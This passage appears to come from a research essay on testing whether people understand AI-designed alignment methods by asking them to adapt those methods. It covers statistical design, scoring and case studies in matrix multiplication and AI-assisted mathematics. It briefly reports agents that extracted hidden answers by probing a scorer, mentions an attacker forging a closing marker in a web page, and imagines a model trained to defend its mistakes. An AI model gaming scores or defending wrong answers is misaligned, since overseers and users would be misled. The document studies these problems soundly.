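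They also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, the method tested was a different one, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat task. This method uses the strong model's own preferences between replies to find labels from the weak model that are probably wrong, and corrects them before training. On the production data, those preferences were too weak for the method to correct much.

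If organisers had used Sonnet 4 as a target case, 20 researchers might all have failed and appeared not to understand the method. But the people at Anthropic who tried it on Sonnet 4 understood it well enough to say which signal was missing. Their attempt doesn't prove that the method can't work on Sonnet 4, because they asked the model only for a one-letter answer. They suspect that a better prompt, such as one that let the model reason first, might have given a stronger signal.

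A failed attempt therefore leaves portability open, and organisers can settle the matter only by finding an adaptation that works. I would suggest the following check:

1. Confirm that the unmodified method fails in the target case.
2. Ask specialists who will not take part to find an adaptation. They may use AI agents, because the ban applies only to participants.
3. Train the adapted model again from several random starting points, and test it on questions that nobody used while developing it.
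4. Remove whatever the adaptation takes from the source method. If it still works, the specialists have invented a new method and have not shown that the old one is portable.
5. Have someone who knows the solution write and train it without AI. If this takes her most of the time limit, participants will have no time left to think.

An agent's solution establishes portability even if nobody understands it, but it doesn't show that a person could find one. To show that, organisers need at least one specialist in a pilot to solve the case without AI and without having seen the answer.

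If the search fails, they should choose another target case unless they can argue that no adaptation is possible, as with the model that recognises every test its developer can write.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose the organisers expect 60% of the full-material group to pass and 30% of the problem-only group. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it is real. They also accept the usual 5% risk of reporting a difference that is not there. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

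n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two pass rates, 0.6 and 0.3, and m is their average, 0.45. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives:

n = [1.96 × 0.704 + 0.84 × 0.671]² / 0.09 ≈ 42

A more cautious version of the formula, which allows for the fact that passes come in whole numbers, gives 49.

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, two groups of 42 people working eight hours each would cost 84 × 8 × $150 = $100,800, and all four groups would cost twice as much. Eight hours is optimistic. If participants had two days to study the method and three to adapt it, two groups would cost $504,000, excluding computing time.

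It may be even harder to find 84 qualified people. Chen and colleagues had 28 researchers. A comparison between two groups of 14 would have only about 35% power to detect a real difference between pass rates of 60% and 30%. A typical result would be eight passes against four, but a gap at least that large would turn up about a quarter of the time even if both groups were equally likely to pass. Groups of about 15 are large enough to detect only a huge difference, such as 80% against 30%.

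Organisers can detect a difference between groups with fewer people by comparing scores instead of pass rates. In a pass rate, someone who just misses the pass mark counts the same as someone who achieves nothing. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, pass rates of 60% and 30% correspond to average scores about 0.78 standard deviations apart. Detecting that difference takes about 27 people per group using scores, instead of 42 using pass rates.

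To compare AI-designed with human-designed methods, each participant can adapt one of each, in random order. Differences in skill between people then matter less, because each person's two results are compared with each other. This design works only if the two methods have little in common. It doesn't work for the other comparisons, because someone who has read the explanation can't then join the code-only group.

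A company with only five suitable researchers cannot run a meaningful comparison. It can still test them, but it should describe what each one did instead of reporting a pass rate.

### What to score

The main score is whether the adaptation works, but people can produce a working one by luck or by trial and error. Organisers can add three scores that are easier to collect: how well participants predicted their results, what reasons they gave for their changes, and whether they knew which parts of the method mattered.

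Researchers should choose one score as the main result before the test. Comparing the full-material group with three other groups on four scores takes 12 comparisons. Even if no real differences exist, the chance that at least one comparison looks significant at the 5% level is about 46%, assuming the 12 are independent. The score on hidden tests is the best choice for the main result because it involves the least human judgement.

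**Hidden tests.** Participants need some feedback while they work, so they see scores on a practice set. The organisers then run each finished adaptation once on questions the participant has never been scored on. Wen and colleagues' agents, which worked without this separation, could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some learned the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. A human participant probably wouldn't do that, but one who tries 40 variations and keeps the best will also benefit from lucky scores.

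The result is easier to interpret as a share of what the organisers' own solution achieved:

score = (participant's result − unmodified method's result) / (organisers' result − unmodified method's result)

Suppose the model resists pressure on 40% of questions after training with the unmodified recipe and on 80% with the organisers' solution. A participant whose version reaches 70% scores 0.75, and one who beats the organisers' solution scores above 1. The organisers might pass anyone who scores at least 0.5, provided the model's general abilities have not declined by more than an agreed amount. They can score the problem-only group on the same scale.

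Before each run, the participant writes down a prediction and how confident she is in it, for example "80% likely that sycophancy falls by at least 10 points". The organisers can score this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If sycophancy falls by at least 10 points, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

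Participants can raise this score by making only obvious predictions, such as that a run with no training will change nothing. So the organisers should also ask everyone who studied the source method the same ten questions about runs the organisers have already done, and use those answers to compare people.

**Reasons.** For each change, the participant writes two or three sentences about why the original part did not work in the target case and what the new part does instead. Two specialists grade each reason separately on a simple scale:

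- 0 if the reason is missing or would fit almost any change ("this makes training more stable");
- 1 if it names a relevant cause but does not connect it to this change;
- 2 if it explains why the target case needs the change and what would happen without it.

The graders should not know which group the participant was in or whether her adaptation worked, because a reason sounds better when the reader knows that the result was good. They should also ignore whether she uses the terms in the official explanation, because only the full-material group can copy them. A participant who failed to make the Sonnet 4 method work but identified the faint signal would deserve a 2 for the reason she gave and close to 0 on the hidden tests.

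The organisers can use ablation, which means removing one part at a time, to check whether a participant correctly judged which parts of the method matter. If she left out a part of the source method, they put it back. They should run these tests in the target case, since a part that was essential in the original may be useless there. The invented results below are for a participant who moved the sycophancy recipe to a diffusion language model.

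| Part | Her decision | What the organisers find | Good decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt for the teacher | Kept | Without it, the hidden-test score falls from 0.80 to 0.02 | Yes |
| Same hidden tokens for both models | Added | Without it, the score falls to 0.35 | Yes |
| Fresh answers during training | Kept | Without them, the score stays at 0.79 | Harmless, but unnecessary |
| Anchor pairs | Dropped | With them, the score stays at 0.80, but arithmetic improves by 9 points | No |

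The organisers would have missed the mistake with the anchor pairs if they had measured only sycophancy. They should penalise the researcher more for dropping an important part than for keeping a useless one. A cautious researcher with three days may sensibly keep a harmless part, so it helps to ask her beforehand which parts she thinks are essential and which she kept just in case.

Ablation can also mislead when two parts do the same job. Suppose the anchor pairs and a very low learning rate, which keeps each adjustment to the model small, both protect the model's arithmetic. Removing either one has no effect, so both look useless, but removing both ruins the arithmetic. If a participant wrote that she could drop either part but not both, the single ablations would seem to contradict her even though she was right. The organisers should therefore also remove pairs of parts that might do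 the same job.

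## What a pass and a failure show

A person can adapt the source method without understanding it, or understand it and still fail to adapt it. A pass or a failure is therefore evidence about the person's understanding, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often people with and without that understanding pass.

### Working the numbers

The pass rates in this example are invented. Suppose 100 researchers take the test and half of them understand the source method. In a near case, 70% of those who understand it pass, and so do 20% of those who don't. That makes 35 passes from people who understand the method and 10 from people who don't, so 78% of those who pass understand it. Of the 55 who fail, 15 understand it, or 27%.

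In a case far from the original, perhaps only 30% of the people who understand the method pass, and 2% of those who don't. If 100 people take the test and half of them understand the method, 15 of the 16 who pass understand it, but so do 35 of the 84 who fail.

| | Near case | Far case |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of people who understand | 70% | 30% |
| Pass rate of people who don't | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that someone who passes understands | 78% | 94% |
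| Chance that someone who fails understands | 27% | 42% |

A far case suits a developer who needs to be confident that a particular person understands the method, such as the engineer who will repair it in an emergency. A near case is better for finding out which researchers need more training, because failing it is stronger evidence that someone doesn't understand. If the developer assumes that everyone who passes understands and everyone who fails doesn't, it will judge 75 of the 100 people correctly in the near case and 64 in the far one.

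Someone who passes the near case and fails the far one has about a 71% chance of understanding the method. This assumes that among people with the same understanding, passing one case doesn't make passing the other more likely. This assumption is probably false, because a fast programmer has an advantage in both.

The starting probability also matters. If only 20 of the 100 researchers understand the method, a near pass raises the chance that a given researcher understands it from 20% to just 47%, and a far pass raises it to 79%. Developers should keep this in mind with complicated AI-designed methods, which perhaps very few people understand.

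The 2% is the least secure of these numbers. If people who don't understand the method pass the far case 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that someone understands it to 75%, slightly less than a near pass does. A hard target case is therefore worth the effort only if organisers have blocked ways to pass it without understanding the method.

The problem-only group attempts the target case without seeing the source method, so organisers can use its pass rate to estimate how often people pass without understanding the method. It is harder to estimate how often people who do understand the method pass, because organisers would already have to know who understands it. One option is to ask the designers of a human-made method to adapt it to a case of similar difficulty. The designers presumably understand their own method, so if only three in ten succeed, a failure by anyone else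 is only weak evidence that the person lacks understanding.

### Other ways to pass

A participant may pass by trying many changes by hand, by writing a program to try them, or by using what she knew before the test. She may also pass because the target needed no real adaptation.

| Other explanation of a pass | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Trial and error | She needed few runs and correctly predicted what most of them would do |
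| Automated search | The same search, with the same computing time, fails when it starts from something other than the source method |
| Prior knowledge | Equally experienced specialists who have not seen the source method do much worse |
| Easy target | The unmodified method fails, and so does every combination of its existing settings |

A comparison between groups accounts for prior knowledge only on average. One participant may have written a paper on the technique the target case requires. Before she reads the source method, organisers can ask her to spend an hour sketching how she would tackle the original alignment failure. If her sketch already contains the method's central idea, her later success is weak evidence of what she learned from the AI system's version.

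People in fields other than alignment have already extended several AI-made results. Nobody set these cases up as tests of understanding, but they show what the rival explanations look like in practice.

### Improving AlphaTensor's scheme by random search

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight ordinary multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Programs can multiply large matrices by splitting them into blocks and applying such a method repeatedly, so removing one multiplication from the method removes many from the whole calculation.

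In October 2022 DeepMind published results from AlphaTensor, a machine learning system that searches for these schemes. It had found one for 5×5 matrices that uses 96 multiplications, two fewer than the previous record. The scheme works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, as with single bits. Later that month, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) cut the number to 95 in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$*.

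They explained their technique in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022). A scheme is a list of products. In each product, a comes from the first matrix, b comes from the second, and c records where the result goes in the answer. If two products share the factor a, a "flip" rewrites them as two different products with the same total:

a·b·c + a·b′·c′ = a·(b + b′)·c + a·b′·(c′ − c)

This saves nothing by itself, but after enough flips the scheme may contain three products that fit into two:

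a·b·c + a·b′·c′ + a·(b + b′)·c″ = a·b·(c + c″) + a·b′·(c′ + c″)

A program makes random flips until it finds such a reduction. Kauers and Moosbauer reached 95 multiplications by starting from AlphaTensor's scheme and transforming it until they could remove one.

The improvement therefore relied heavily on automated search. Neither the program nor the people running it needed an explanation of why AlphaTensor's scheme had 96 multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer also supplied a natural control. AlphaTensor had found a scheme for 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. Their technique produced a different 47-multiplication scheme starting from the standard method, which uses 64, so they didn't need AlphaTensor's result for that size.

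They did understand multiplication schemes in general. They proved that anyone who replaces two products with two genuinely different ones must start from a pair with a common factor and keep that factor. So flips cover nearly everything one can do with two products at a time. A tester would have been right to pass them on their understanding of the subject, but would have learned almost nothing about whether they understood AlphaTensor's particular scheme. Their short paper describes no help from AI apart from the starting scheme.

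### Removing complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme

In May 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on language models, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than using Strassen's method twice. But the new scheme used complex numbers, and a computer needs at least three ordinary multiplications for each complex one. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) converted it into a scheme that uses only ordinary fractions and still needs 48.

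They began with a fact about matrix multiplication that mathematicians have used for decades. If V is a matrix with an inverse V⁻¹, then:

A × B = (A × V) × (V⁻¹ × B)

Each choice of V and two other matrices like it turns one scheme into another with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues had to find out whether any scheme obtained this way from AlphaEvolve's avoided complex numbers.

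Checking all 48 products for each choice would have been laborious, but the scheme is highly symmetrical, so some changes of this kind only reorder its products. Dumas and colleagues used 32 of these symmetries to sort the products into families of 16 and 32, each of which can be generated from one product. They then only needed a change that removed complex numbers from those two products and four basic symmetries, because this would also remove them from the other 46 products. They found one, and used the same approach on AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, which takes 63 multiplications.

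This looks much more like understanding the source result. The new scheme is AlphaEvolve's in another form, and Dumas and colleagues found it by using the structure of the original. They also succeeded twice. They relied partly on computer search, including "guided algebraic searches" for the second scheme, but people had narrowed down what to search for.

The remaining alternative explanation for success is prior knowledge. Dumas and colleagues had already used such transformations to make Strassen's method more accurate, so they knew the right technique before they worked on AlphaEvolve's scheme. They also write that little is known about where the symmetries of such schemes come from. They could use a property of the AI system's result without being able to explain why the result had it. A researcher could likewise adapt an alignment method by relying on a regularity she has noticed but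 cannot explain.

Dumas and colleagues don't report using AI for this work. That is weaker evidence of unaided work in a 2025 paper than it would be in one from 2022, so their case is best treated as unconfirmed.

### DiscoPOP

In the example closest to alignment, *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and Holt (2024) repeatedly asked a language model to propose loss functions for preference optimisation, tested them, and gave the model the scores. The best result, which they named DiscoPOP, blends two known losses, the logistic loss that DPO uses and an exponential one.

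Let m be the margin by which the model in training favours the preferred answer, measured as in DPO. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and the exponential loss is e⁻ᵐ. When m is 3, both are about 0.05. When m is −3, the model favours the wrong answer, and the logistic loss is about 3 while the exponential loss is about 20. The exponential loss pushes much harder on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. Anyone adapting DiscoPOP to data with many mislabelled pairs would have to consider this, because a mislabelled pair also looks like one the model gets badly wrong.

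Lu and colleagues report that DiscoPOP transferred successfully to tasks they had not used to discover it. This is good evidence that the method is portable, but nobody had to adapt it.

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) comes closer to an adaptation. It points out that DiscoPOP changes one part of the training objective while its own method learns another, and it suggests combining the two. Seeing that the two parts are separable takes some understanding of both methods. But the paper leaves the combination to future work, so there is no working adaptation to score. The paper's discussion of DiscoPOP doesn't mention whether its authors used AI.

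### Mathematics in 2026

AI systems produced many more results in 2026, and the people who worked with them often described who did what. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, survey such accounts in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They consider separately where the question came from, how AI helped answer it, who checked the reasoning and computations, and who turned the result into an explanation for people. People chose the question in all 24 entries in their table. No entry documents people extending an AI-made result without AI.

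In the clearest case of a result without full understanding, Dimitris Papailiopoulos directed AI agents that calculated, to within one hundredth of a bit, how much information a channel can carry when it deletes bits at positions the receiver doesn't know. The agents developed the arguments, reviewed one another's proofs and drafted the manuscript. Papailiopoulos said publicly that he didn't fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan therefore treat the result as provisional, although programs can rigorously check its numerical parts. Asking Papailiopoulos to extend the proof, without AI, to a channel that also inserts bits would be close to the modification test.

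Tian and Narayanan warn that clear prose alone doesn't show how well an author understands an argument, because the author can have an AI system write the explanation.

Other authors did more of the reconstruction. In one entry, GPT-5.6 Sol found a proof about the entropy of certain random bits under the guidance of Y. Wu, who then simplified the approach, developed a self-contained proof and wrote the paper. Rebuilding an argument like this is good evidence of understanding, although it explains the original result rather than adapting it to a new one.

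The closest thing to an extension concerns the Courtade–Kumar conjecture. It says that if you can keep only one bit of information about a string of random bits, no choice tells you more about a noisy copy of the string than copying one of the original bits. Mahdavifar and Beirami directed AI systems that produced a proof, and proof-checking software confirmed it. They then studied what happens when you can keep several bits. They found that a summary based on an error-correcting code can beat copying if you keep eight or more bits and the noise is strong enough. Their searches found no such exception for two to seven bits.

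They chose the constructions and the questions to investigate, but they also used AI, so this isn't an unaided pass. It also doesn't show that they understood the one-bit proof, because a counterexample to the broader claim needn't use any of that proof. Two other teams and an internal OpenAI model also produced proofs of the one-bit conjecture in 2026. A participant asked to extend one of these proofs could borrow ideas from the others, and organisers would struggle to tell which one she had understood.

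Prior knowledge makes another entry harder to interpret. Weindel and Heckel had a language model propose programs for building codes that survive deleted bits. For a single deletion, they derived a theorem from one of the discovered functions, and it led them to a code that specialists already knew and believed to be the best possible. They may have worked out what the function did, or they may have recognised the code.

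### Other reasons to fail

A team can also fail for reasons other than poor understanding, and the most basic is that the method can't be adapted. In an example that Dumas and colleagues mention, Igor Kaporin announced a result similar to AlphaEvolve's in 2024, and Moran, Schwartz and Yuan later found that nobody can rewrite his scheme without complex numbers. A team asked to do so would have failed however well it understood the scheme. Anthropic's failed attempt to move a method to Claude Sonnet 4 is a less certain example, since a better prompt might have made the method work.

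If a method might not be portable, a failure is weaker evidence against understanding, but a pass is just as informative. Suppose there is a 30% chance that nobody could make the source method work in the near case above. A pass still raises the probability of understanding to 78%, because it proves that the adaptation was possible. A failure lowers it to 37% rather than 27%.

This matters most when everyone fails. Suppose the organisers start with a 30% chance that the method isn't portable, a 35% chance that it is portable and half the researchers understand it, and a 35% chance that it is portable and nobody understands it. If ten people then try the near case and all fail, the organisers should be about 89% confident that the method isn't portable and only 11% confident that nobody understands it. If they had found a working adaptation beforehand, the same ten failures would make them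 about 98% confident that nobody understands it.

Participants may also fail because they had too little time. Organisers can record the score at the deadline and then let people continue for another two days. Someone who succeeds on the first extra morning was probably already taking the right approach. Organisers should report the two scores separately, because the developer may care about how quickly people can repair the method.

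A participant may also fail because her general skills are weak. The baseline coding task can identify people who struggle with training code, but a good programmer can still be a poor experimenter. To check for this, organisers can give her a case of similar difficulty based on a method she has used for years. If she fails that too, the results show more about her research skills than about her grasp of the AI-designed method.

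Finally, the pass mark may be out of reach for any method. If 10% of the reference answers in a benchmark are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%, and nobody can honestly reach a pass mark of 95%. This differs from poor portability, because replacing the source method wouldn't help. Organisers can avoid this problem by checking the answers and setting the pass mark below their own solution's score.

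After a failure, they can also give hints one at a time. In the web-page example, they might first tell the participant that an attacker can forge the closing marker, then that the repair involves the marker and not the mix of pages. If the first hint is enough, she understood the method but hadn't noticed which assumption failed. If she is still stuck after the second, she probably didn't know what the marker was for. Success after a hint shouldn't count as a pass, but the developer can learn from it what to explain better.

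### What a clean pass leaves open

If a participant passes a far case with few attempts, accurate predictions and good reasons, and the comparison groups rule out the rival explanations, the developer can be fairly confident that she understands the source method. The developer still doesn't know whether the method is safe, because a person can understand a method perfectly and know that it will fail under some conditions.

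A participant can pass even if the method has a flaw that the target case doesn't test. For example, "Counterfactual-rebuttal DPO" might teach a model to defend its mistakes. Suppose a participant adapts it to a diffusion language model, and the users in the benchmark are always wrong. She passes because her model keeps its answers. But when a real user correctly points out that the model's code will delete the wrong files, the model replies that the code is fine. The original method has the same flaw, and the test scores don't reveal it.

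Tian and Narayanan judge a computer-assisted proof by its weakest necessary step. Even if a program verifies a calculation exactly, the theorem remains provisional until someone has checked the argument that connects the calculation to it. In alignment, the benchmark score is the calculation, and the claim that a good score means good behaviour in real use is the connecting argument. Adapting a method to a second benchmark produces another score, but may do little to strengthen that argument.

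The participant's understanding may also go out of date. An automated alignment researcher can revise a method overnight, and a part that was essential may be gone two months later. People also forget details, and may lose the ability to work without AI if they rarely do it. Organisers could retest a few people after each major revision, perhaps with what-if questions about the parts that changed, which would take much less work than a new target case.

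Some knowledge stays useful for longer than the result that prompted it. Kauers and Moosbauer's scheme with 95 multiplications was one entry in a table of records, but other researchers kept using their flips. *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (2023) built on the technique, and *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026) ran a version of it on graphics processors. Similarly, a researcher who has learned why self-distillation needs a teacher with some advantage over the student can probably use that idea after the recipe changes, while someone who has learned only the best ratio of training examples will have to start again.

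### Whether people who can rebuild a method find its flaws

Supporters of the test can reasonably reply that people who can rebuild a method know what each part does and assumes, so they should be better at noticing when an assumption is false. On this view, a pass shows whose safety review the developer should trust, but it doesn't show that the method is safe.

How much this helps depends on how much better those people are at finding flaws. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance the method has a serious flaw, and that a reviewer who understands the method would find it 50% of the time, while one who doesn't would find it 20% of the time. If someone who passed the near case looks for flaws and finds none, the chance of a flaw falls to 27%. If someone who failed does the same, it falls to 32%, a difference of only five points. But if reviewers who understand the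 method would find the flaw 90% of the time, the chance falls to 15% after a review by someone who passed and 29% after a review by someone who failed. With either set of numbers, the chance of a flaw stays at 40% until someone carries out the review.

Nobody has measured these rates for people who have taken the modification test. Other evidence is indirect, though some of it is encouraging. In Naur's compiler example, the group that understood the design saw at once that the other group's patches would damage it. Tian and Narayanan observe that rebuilding an AI-made argument can reveal a missing condition, or a mismatch between a program and the theorem it is meant to support, but they don't count how often this happened in the cases they survey.

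The matrix multiplication work is a suggestive example. AlphaEvolve's scheme was a success because it used 48 multiplications, but that count doesn't show how quickly rounding errors build up. The people who had removed the scheme's complex numbers later studied this problem in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026). Their skill at transforming the scheme helped them improve a property that the original score didn't measure. But they had studied the accuracy of Strassen's method before AlphaEvolve's result appeared, so they may have looked for the problem because of that earlier work.

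Balepur and colleagues' experiment is less encouraging, since it suggests that people can extend code they don't understand well. People who have spent a week getting a method to work may also be reluctant to find fault with it, or may look mainly at the parts they had to change.

Organisers could test the reply directly by planting flaws. They might take 20 researchers who have studied the same source method and give them three days, with half adapting the method to a new case and half reviewing it. Everyone would then get one day to examine a version of the method with four planted flaws, none related to the new case. If the group that adapted the method finds more of the flaws, that would support using the test to choose reviewers. If the group that reviewed it finds more, a developer concerned mainly with safety should probably pay for more reviewing instead.
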